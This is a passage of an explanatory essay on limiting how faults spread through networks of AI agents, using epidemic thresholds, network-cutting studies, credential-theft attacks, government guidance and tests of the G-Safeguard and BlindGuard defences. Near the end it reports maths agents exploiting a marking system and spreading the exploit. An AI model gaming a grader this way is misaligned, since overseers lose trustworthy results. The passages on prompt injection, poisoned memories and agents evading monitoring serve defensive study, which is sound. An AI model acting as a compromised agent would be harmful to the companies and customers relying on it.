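Most faults do not cross every link, so the company can leave more links between groups in place. Ball and colleagues studied diseases that spread easily inside groups such as households or schools and less easily between them. Their method treats the outbreak inside one group as a unit and counts how many other groups it infects.

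The reproduction number for segments is the average number of other segments in which one segment's outbreak starts a new one. It equals μ times the average number of outside links per agent times the transmission probability of those links, where μ is the average number of agents affected inside a segment, including the first, when the fault can use only the links inside that segment. Spread between segments dies out if the reproduction number is below 1, but if it is above 1, a fault can reach a fixed share of the segments, however many there are.

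Suppose that the $14 price affects 30 of the 50 agents in a segment on average, that there is one outside link for every ten agents, and that the price crosses an outside link 20 per cent of the time. Then

30 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6,

and the error is contained. It may still leave its first segment. On average it affects 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 segments, or 75 agents in all.

Now suppose that the segments have 200 agents each and that the price still affects 60 per cent of a segment, which is 120 agents. The agents have as many outside links as before, and those links are no more likely to carry the price, but

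120 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.4,

and the error can spread from segment to segment. A larger segment is more dangerous because an outbreak inside it reaches more agents with outside links.

In the company of 1,000, one outside link for every ten agents means 50 exceptions, since each exception has two ends. If transmission is certain, 50 exceptions would join over 99 per cent of the segments. With μ = 30 and a transmission probability of 0.2, the threshold is 1,000 / (2 × 30 × 0.2), or about 83 exceptions. With μ = 50 and certain transmission, it is ten, as before.

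#### Reducing spread inside a segment

Segment size matters much less if the fault spreads poorly inside the segment. When each affected agent passes the price to an average of 0.6 others in its segment, μ is at most about 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5, whether the segment has 50 agents or 1,000. Above the local threshold, μ grows in proportion to segment size. Ball and colleagues show that it is about ns², where n is the number of agents in the segment and s is the share that a large local outbreak affects. The share is squared because the first agent starts a large outbreak only with probability s, and the outbreak then affects ns agents, so halving s cuts μ to a quarter.

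Their example of vaccination shows how much this can matter. The population is divided into groups of 1,000, and each infected person infects about three others inside the group and one outside it. The reproduction number for groups is about 900. The health service has enough vaccine for 80 per cent of the population and can use it in two ways:

- If it vaccinates everyone in 80 per cent of the groups, the number falls only to 180, because the disease spreads as easily as before inside the other groups.
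- If it vaccinates 80 per cent of the people in every group, each infected person infects only 0.6 others inside the group. Then μ falls to 2.5, and the reproduction number is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

For the appliance company, a vaccinated agent would be one that checks each price against an old invoice before using it. The example suggests spreading such agents across all segments instead of fully protecting a few.

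A few weak groups can undo this protection. Ball and colleagues found that the second plan fails if coverage is only 50 per cent in 1 per cent of the groups. In a weak group, an infected person infects 1.5 others, and μ is about 170. A random outside contact reaches an unvaccinated person in such a group once in 200 times, which adds 170/200 = 0.85 to the reproduction number. The well-covered groups contribute about 0.5, so the total is about 1.35.

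#### Unequal segments, gateways and agents in two segments

A company's segments are rarely all the same size. *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009), a survey, points out that infection from outside is more likely to enter a large household because more people live there, so the average μ must give large segments more weight. Suppose the company has 16 segments of 25 agents and four of 150. There are still 20 segments with an average of 50 agents, but 60 per cent of the agents are in the four large ones. If an outbreak affects 60 per cent of whichever segment it enters, the weighted μ is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 90 = 60 instead of 30. The reproduction number doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, which is enough for the error to spread.

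The simple product also assumes that each outside contact is with a new random agent. *Evaluation of vaccination strategies for SIR epidemics on random networks* (2016) instead uses fixed links between households and subtracts one link from the count, because the link through which an infection arrived cannot carry it to a new household.

This correction affects the common practice of sending a segment's outside traffic through one gateway agent. Suppose each segment has five outside links and the price arrives through one of them, leaving four. If the links belong to five different agents, and the price reaches about 60 per cent of the segment, the reproduction number is about 4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48. If one gateway has all five links, it is always the first agent affected, and the number rises to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. A gateway without a filter can therefore make spread between segments easier, but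 using a gateway means the company has only one place to put a filter.

Some agents may belong to two segments. *An epidemic model on a network having two group structures* (2024) extends the threshold to people who have both a household and a workplace. The local outbreak includes everyone the infection can reach through households and workplaces. If one reporting agent works in both purchasing and support, the company should count the two segments together when it estimates μ, unless that agent is unlikely to pass the price from one to the other.

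### Filtering links instead of cutting them

A filter lowers the transmission probability of a link without removing it. The spreading threshold for the thin ring, where each agent has one neighbour on either side, used a single probability for all links. Becchetti and colleagues also proved a version with two, in which p₁ applies to local links, p₂ applies to shortcuts, and c is the average number of shortcuts per agent. A fault at one agent can reach a fixed share of a very large network if

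p₁ + c·p₁p₂ + c·p₂ > 1.

The derivation is the same as for a single probability, except that p₁ determines the size of a local outbreak and p₂ determines how many shortcuts carry the fault onward. The derivation is also an example of the two-level calculation, which Ball and colleagues had applied to a ring with random long-range contacts.

With one shortcut per agent and p₁ = 0.8, a local outbreak affects nine agents on average. The condition becomes 0.8 + 1.8p₂ > 1, so the filters must keep p₂ below 0.11. If faults would cross shortcuts as easily as local links without the filters, the filters must stop about 86 per cent of the faults that would cross shortcuts. The table gives the limit for other cases.

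| Local transmission (p₁) | Limit on p₂ with 500 shortcuts (c = 1) | Limit on p₂ with 50 shortcuts (c = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | no filter needed |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | no filter needed |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.26 |

Only the product c·p₂ appears in the condition, so a filter that halves p₂ gives the same protection as cutting half of the shortcuts at random.

Becchetti and colleagues note that p₁ and p₂ have equal roles in the condition when c = 1, although there are only half as many shortcuts as local links. Reducing transmission on one shortcut therefore does as much as reducing it by the same amount on two local links.

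The limit on p₂ applies to all the messages an affected agent sends across a shortcut taken together, not to each one. If a filter misses 5 per cent of bad messages and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent after two attempts, which is within the limit of 0.11, but 14 per cent after three and 40 per cent after ten. An honest agent that repeats the same $14 message may be blocked every time, because the filter is likely to treat identical messages alike. Attempts are closer to independent when an attacker rewords a malicious instruction each time.

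The filters must be stricter on rings where each agent has more neighbours, because local outbreaks are larger there. On the company's ring, where each agent has ten neighbours, a fault can often spread all the way round without shortcuts, so containing it would also require filters or cuts at the segment boundaries.

### Which links to cut first

A company that cannot isolate every segment has to choose which links to cut. Cutting links at random does very little in a small-world network. If the appliance company cut 50 of its 5,050 links at random, it would remove half a shortcut on average. Cutting the 50 shortcuts instead would return the average path to about 50 hops, but the intact ring would still connect all the agents.

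Cutting only the shortcuts can still limit how many agents are affected if some agents are not susceptible to the fault. With 50 shortcuts on this ring, a large outbreak is possible once about 40 per cent of agents are susceptible. By Moore and Newman's formula, cutting 25 of the shortcuts raises that share to only 46 per cent, and cutting 45 raises it to 59 per cent. Cutting the last few shortcuts makes the most difference, so a partial programme may achieve less than expected.

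In *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, Holme, Kim and colleagues compared ways of choosing which links and members to remove. One method removed the members with the most links. For links, it multiplied the numbers of links held by the members at the two ends and removed those with the highest product. Another method removed the links that lay on the largest number of shortest paths, and recalculated the paths after every cut. The table shows the results after they had removed 1 per cent. Connection is the average of 1/distance over all pairs, with the original network set to 1, so a lower value means longer paths or more pairs with no path.

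| Network | Connection after cutting links with the most-linked ends | Connection after cutting links on the most shortest paths | Largest group after those path-based cuts | Connection after removing the most-linked members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world (Watts–Strogatz) | 0.89 | 0.54 | 100% | 0.82 |
| Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.98 |
| Model with hubs | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% | 0.88 |
| Internet map | 0.83 | 0.51 | 68% | 0.20 |

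The small-world network had 1,500 members and 4,500 links, so 1 per cent was 45 links, about as many as there were shortcuts. Cutting the 45 links that carried the most shortest paths reduced the connection measure by almost half, but nearly every member stayed in one group. In a company, a fault that crosses every link would therefore spread more slowly but still reach nearly every agent. In the random network, no small set of links mattered much, so segmenting such a network requires cutting many links.

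Recalculating the paths helped because traffic moves to other links when one is cut. When Holme and colleagues ranked the small-world network's links only once, at the start, the connection measure fell to 0.65, compared with 0.54 when they recalculated. A company should therefore update its map of the network as it cuts links.

Where hubs hold the network together, removing a hub does more than cutting a few of its links. The table somewhat overstates this advantage, because removing a member removes all of its links, so 1 per cent of the members may account for far more than 1 per cent of the links. The effect on real networks can still be large. In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási used a map of 6,209 networks that make up the Internet. Removing 2.5 per cent of them at random left the average distance unchanged, but removing the 2.5 per cent with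 the most links more than tripled it. Removing about 3 per cent in this way broke the map into small pieces.

Their results for model networks are less certain. They report that a network without hubs, whose members have four links on average, falls apart when 28 per cent of its members are removed, whether at random or starting with the most linked. The formula in Albert and Barabási's later review gives 75 per cent for random removal. In both works, hubs make a network robust to random losses but fragile when someone removes the hubs.

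The same fragility helps a company that wants to contain a fault. The company can rarely switch off an orchestrator, but it can give each segment a separate one or filter what the orchestrator sends out. Cutting links at random would probably miss the few that matter.

Agents that join segments may have fewer links than other agents. For example, a bookkeeping agent with six links may be the only connection between two departments, while a purchasing agent has 30 links to its own colleagues. In simulations, Salathé and Jones vaccinated a limited number of people before each epidemic. When communities were strongly separated and vaccine was scarce, choosing people who lay on many shortest paths led to fewer infections than choosing those with the most contacts. Counting all routes between people, with more weight on shorter ones, worked best overall. Gong, Tang and colleagues combine the two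 criteria in *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (2013) by looking for "bridge hubs", which have many links to other communities.

*On the role of diffusion dynamics on community-aware centrality measures* examines which starting members produce the largest outbreaks. In real networks with strong communities, it was always the members that bridged communities. In networks with weak communities, bridges produced larger outbreaks when there were few starting members, and hubs did when there were many. Hubs also produced larger outbreaks at first in a model where members adopt something only after enough of their neighbours have. A company worried about claims that agents accept only after hearing them from several sources may therefore need to watch its hubs before its bridges.

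A company without a complete map can still look for bridges. Salathé and Jones propose following a random path from agent to agent and checking each new agent for links back to those already visited. An agent in the same community usually has several. If the new agent has only the link just used, and two of its other neighbours have no links back either, the path has probably entered another community, and the agent before it is a likely bridge. In simulations, this method usually protected populations better than protecting random contacts of random people. It did slightly worse when the communities were almost separate, because outbreaks then rarely left their first community and protecting bridges helped little.

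## Segmentation in real systems

Organisations divided their computer networks into segments long before they had AI agents. An intruder uses logins and permissions to move through a network, much as a fault spreads among agents through messages and files.

### Stolen logins in a large organisation

An office computer usually stores proof of a user's login so that the user does not have to enter a password for every task. An intruder who controls the computer can use that proof to take over any other computer on which the user has administrator rights, and then use the rights of anyone else logged in there. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) calls this an identity snowball attack.

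They mapped how far such an attack could spread in one large organisation, using 8.5 days of login records from March 2007. The map covers 197,631 computers and 91,563 accounts, with about 4.5 million one-way links. Links run from a computer to each account logged in to it, from an account to its groups, and from an account or group to the computers it can administer.

Of 1,000 computers picked at random from those in use, 981 would have given an intruder a path to more than 1,000 others. In a smaller sample, an intruder starting at a typical computer could have reached over 700 others within a day, even if every computer erased its stored logins immediately.

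Heat-ray is a program that searches for small sets of links whose removal would separate many computers from one another. It proposes changes to an administrator, who accepts only those that would not stop people doing their jobs. The program uses these decisions to estimate which other changes would be acceptable, then makes new proposals. Dunagan and colleagues compared it with two simpler rules. One selected groups with many members and administrator rights on many computers. The other selected accounts that could administer many computers and also logged in to many, and limited each account to a single computer.

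| Method | Starting computers, out of 1,000, with a path to more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Heat-ray, one round | 453 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |
| Simple rule for groups | 503 |
| Simple rule for accounts | 776 |
| Both simple rules | 240 |

The simple rules treat each group or account separately, while Heat-ray uses the paths across the whole map. Holme and colleagues found a similar advantage in cutting the links that lie on the largest number of shortest paths, rather than the links whose endpoints have the most connections.

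In the first round, 78 changes cut the number of dangerous starting points by more than half. One change could remove many links because groups with thousands of members had administrator rights on some computers. Over ten rounds, which took less than three hours in total, the researchers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals. (The counts by type of change add up to 2,217, so some changes may be counted twice.) They left the remaining proposals alone, and a company should expect people to need many of the links that look dangerous on a map.

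These results are predictions from the map, not measurements of a network after the changes. The researchers judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines based on their work with the organisation's administrators. They also assumed that an intruder can cross every link, which means transmission is certain. A computer that could reach 900 others after the changes would count as a success. The last 41 may be hard to remove, since people with important administrative duties need some computer to log in to.

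When Dunagan and colleagues wrote, they knew of no such attack on the internal network of a large company. In June 2017, the malware NotPetya carried out this kind of attack automatically. It entered companies through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread through a flaw in Windows and through logins stolen from computers it had already infected. The stolen logins let it infect computers that didn't have the flaw. The shipping company Maersk was among those that had to rebuild much of their networks. NotPetya shows how far a fault can travel when little separates one office's computers from another's, but we can't tell from a single attack how much damage segmentation would have prevented.

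Agents have accounts and permissions too. If the appliance company's purchasing agent can change the price file, the stock plan and the repair quotes, anyone who controls that agent can change all three.

### Official guidance for networks and agents

Current guidance on computer networks starts from a principle called zero trust. According to TechInformed's summary of the version from NIST, the US standards agency, a system should not trust anyone merely because of where they are on the network or who owns their device. It checks identity and permission before it grants access.

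*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, applies this principle by recommending small segments with a checkpoint at each boundary that refuses every connection unless a rule allows it. If a company keeps all its servers in one segment, an intruder on any office computer could try to reach them. Under CISA's approach, each server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its work.

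CISA recommends making the change in four phases, one part of the network at a time:

1. Choose what to segment.
2. Find everything it depends on.
3. Decide the rules.
4. Test the rules and put them into effect.

During testing, the checkpoints can record forbidden connections without blocking them, which reveals dependencies the planners missed. The appliance company could do the same before it blocks messages from purchasing to reporting. A month of testing might still miss a link the company needs only for its annual accounts. CISA also advises organisations to work out how an intruder could bypass each barrier, and to monitor any bypass they cannot close.

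Six government agencies, including CISA, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It recommends segmentation to limit the damage from a failing AI agent, separate domains for high-risk agents, and strict controls wherever one agent hands work to another. It also recommends keeping agents where they cannot alter the logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase evidence of what it did.

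One of their scenarios follows the same path as an identity snowball attack. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool that a customer-support agent uses. The agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up, so the attacker can use the agent to manage customers' accounts. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker move to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

The isolation advice gives no maximum segment size and no limit on exceptions, so a company has to work these out from its own network. Identity checks don't catch every fault either. The agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys and prove its identity whenever it communicates, which makes it harder for an attacker to impersonate the purchasing agent. But the $14 price comes from the real purchasing agent, which has permission to send prices, so the message passes both the identity and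 permission checks.

A network barrier can block a forbidden connection without reading the traffic, but a barrier between agents often has to judge the text of a permitted message. The agencies therefore also recommend filters for malicious instructions and a second agent that checks new tasks against company policy. These filters would probably not stop the $14 price, which is an ordinary number in an ordinary message, but a gateway could compare it with the last invoice. A gateway that also rewrites messages may lose details, as agents that merge reports do.

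### Cutting off suspect agents

Segments are usually fixed in advance, but a company could leave agents connected until one behaves suspiciously. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach. Its program represents a conversation as a network of agents, with each agent's messages attached to it and links showing who hears from whom. A neural network designed for such data looks for unusual agents, and the program then cuts links to contain them.

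Wang and colleagues report that the defence recovered over 40 per cent of performance under prompt injection, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in the text an agent reads. If this means 40 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack, a group that fell from 80 to 50 per cent would recover to 62 per cent. That gain is useful, but much of the loss would remain.

G-Safeguard learns from examples in which somebody has already labelled the malicious agents. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, tried to do without such labels. Their program works in four steps:

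1. It converts each agent's answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It combines each agent's list with the averages for its neighbours and for the whole group.
3. In training, it adds random noise to the lists of some normal agents and learns to tell them apart from the rest.
4. In use, it flags the three agents least similar to the others and cuts their links.

Miao and colleagues tested both defences on groups of agents running GPT-4o-mini, an old model by late 2026. Each group had exactly three compromised agents. The table gives the results for prompt injection on common-sense questions, with attack success measured after three rounds of conversation. The detection score is the chance that BlindGuard rates a random compromised agent as more suspicious than a random sound one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

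| Layout | Attack success, no defence | With G-Safeguard | With BlindGuard | BlindGuard's detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 42% | 19% | 24% | 80% |
| Tree | 33% | 19% | 24% | 75% |
| Star | 50% | 19% | 22% | 86% |
| Random | 42% | 19% | 30% | 75% |

Without a defence, the star was the most vulnerable layout, and it gained the most from both programs. G-Safeguard's detection score on the star was 100 per cent, yet attack success was still 19 per cent. Some of that 19 per cent may be questions the agents would have got wrong anyway.

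G-Safeguard did much worse against a kind of attack it hadn't been trained on. Miao and colleagues tested it on false entries in agents' memories. In a star network, its detection score was 96 per cent when it had been trained on that attack, but 64 per cent when it had been trained on prompt injection instead. The attack success rate rose from 1.7 to 10.7 per cent. With BlindGuard, which isn't trained on any attacks, the rate was 7.3 per cent.

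#### When the program cuts off the wrong agents

Isolating the centre of a plain star stops a fault from spreading between the outer agents, even if the program flagged the centre by mistake. It also stops the outer agents from working together. A test that measures only attack success would count the mistaken isolation as a successful defence.

Cutting off the wrong agents can lower or raise attack success, as results for an older detector, DOMINANT, show. Under prompt injection in the star layout, its detection score was 38 per cent, so it usually rated sound agents as more suspicious than compromised ones. Attack success still fell from 50 to 39 per cent. With false memories in the random layout, the detection score was the same, but attack success rose from 24 to 34 per cent. One likely reason is that cutting off sound agents removes correct answers as well as routes for the attack.

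Another problem is that a company would not know in advance how many agents were compromised. BlindGuard always flagged three, which was the correct number in these tests, so for every compromised agent it missed, it cut off a sound one. If five of a company's 1,000 agents were faulty, a detector that finds 80 per cent of faulty agents but also flags 5 per cent of sound ones would flag four faulty agents and about 50 sound ones. Cutting them all off could do more harm than the fault.

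The agents in these tests were also answering the same question, which makes an unusual answer easy to spot. In contrast, a recruitment agent's messages normally differ from a purchasing agent's. A wrong price also barely changes the meaning of a message, so a program that compares overall meaning could easily miss it. Once most agents have adopted the $14 price, an agent that still gives the correct price of $41 is the unusual one.

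#### Acting in time

A detector of this kind needs some output to examine, so it cannot prevent the first error. BlindGuard checks the agents' first answers before other agents receive them. In a test with 50 agents and false memories, the attack success rate without a defence was 5.7 per cent after the first round, 16.3 after the second and 20.9 after the third. With BlindGuard, it was 1.8, 2.7 and 3.8 per cent. About 70 per cent of the undefended growth came between the first and second rounds, so a defence that acted one round late might have been too late to prevent most of it.

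The conversations in these tests took place in rounds, so the program could compare all the answers together. Agents in a company act at different times. Holding each message until there are enough others to compare it with would delay ordinary work, but letting messages through immediately could let an error spread before the program compares them.

Cutting an agent's links also doesn't correct errors it has already passed on. If the company isolates the purchasing agent at noon, the $14 is still in the price file and in the memories of agents that read it that morning. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions so a company can return a system to a known good state. In separate advice in July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also called for ways to interrupt or halt agents where necessary. Stopping the agents that read the file gives staff time to correct it before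 the price spreads further.

### Links missing from the plan

Segmentation works only on links the company knows about. Clark describes a group of Google DeepMind maths agents that had a public bulletin board, private messages and a shared library where any agent could read the file behind every successful submission. One agent found a way to exploit the marking system, and the exploit spread first through the library and later through private messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected.

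Blocking private messages would not have stopped the first stage of that spread, because the library put every reader two hops from every agent that could submit work. The library also published only files that had passed the marking, so the exploit looked like a success. The same could happen in a company whose coding agents save working solutions for one another.

A shared tool that keeps notes from earlier requests can link two segments too. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that tools can return instructions to the model as well as data, and that some of their actions may fall outside the company's monitoring. Some agents can create other agents to handle parts of a task, so the map can change while work is under way. The guidance recommends keeping a register of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any that aren't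 on it.

People also carry text between segments. Suppose the company blocks all traffic between purchasing and support. A manager sees the $14 on a purchasing report and pastes it into a request to a support agent. One agent's output has become another's input, but no connection between them appears in the network logs. The support agent may also trust the price more because a person supplied it. Banning copying would be impractical, but agents can label where a figure came from, as the six agencies recommend for key parts of an agent's answers. A label such as "one supplier quotation, unchecked" would at least warn the manager, if it survives the copying.

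Public websites are outside the company's control. In 2026, AI agents exchanged messages through several public websites besides the German message board, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Two segments with no internal link may still be connected if agents in both can write to and read from the same site. Read-only web access closes this route only if agents cannot send information out by reading a page.

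A fault can also leave the company through one agent and return through another. The purchasing agent might send the wrong price to a supplier's agent, which later quotes it to the stock-planning agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by who can act on such a problem: one organisation can change every link in its own deployment, several organisations can agree on rules for a shared platform, and nobody governs all the agents on the open internet. The appliance company can cut its own links to the supplier, but it cannot segment the supplier's agents. In *When AI agents interact*, Solomon (2026) advises organisations to assume that an agent dealing with unknown parties may be attacked, and to limit its internal access.

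About ten two-way exceptions placed at random can begin to join the company's 20 segments into large groups. But the routes described here are not equally dangerous, because a manager who copies one figure a month carries far less between segments than a shared library that hundreds of agents read every hour.

### What fewer links cost

Any link that a company cuts may also have carried corrections. In the voting example from Niu and colleagues, 32 agents that are each right 65 per cent of the time need 16 links apiece to reach 90 per cent accuracy. Their formula, which settles ties with a coin toss, also gives the effect of dividing the 32 agents into equal segments, with every possible link inside each segment and none between segments.

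| Segments | Agents in each | Links per agent | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 31 | 95.8% |
| 2 | 16 | 15 | 88.7% |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 71.8% |
| 32 | 1 | 0 | 65.0% |

Even dividing the group in half leaves each agent with only 15 others to consult, too few to meet the 90 per cent target. A segment needs at least 17 members.

Containing errors may require fewer links than that. In the case where no network is both accurate and safe, two-thirds of exposed agents repeat an error. Each agent can then have at most 12 links if the reproduction number is to stay below one. With 12 links, the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time, only three percentage points short of the accuracy target. If agents checked claims before repeating them, the network could be both accurate and safe without losing any links. With 16 links per agent, the reproduction number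 falls below one once fewer than about 52 per cent of exposed agents repeat the error.

The conflict is less severe for larger segments because the accuracy formula depends on how many answers an agent receives, not on the size of the deployment. If the appliance company has segments of 50, each agent can have 16 links within its own segment. Segmentation still cuts agents off from information that exists only in another segment. For example, 49 purchasing agents cannot correct a price if the only copy of the old invoice is in bookkeeping.

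All these accuracy figures assume that agents make mistakes independently. If errors are as closely correlated as they were among the agents in the prediction-market experiment, 17 answers are worth only about 1.4 independent ones. Cutting links between such agents would reduce accuracy only slightly, because their agreement was already weak evidence. Links to agents with different evidence are the most worth keeping, and in a segmented company many of them cross a boundary.
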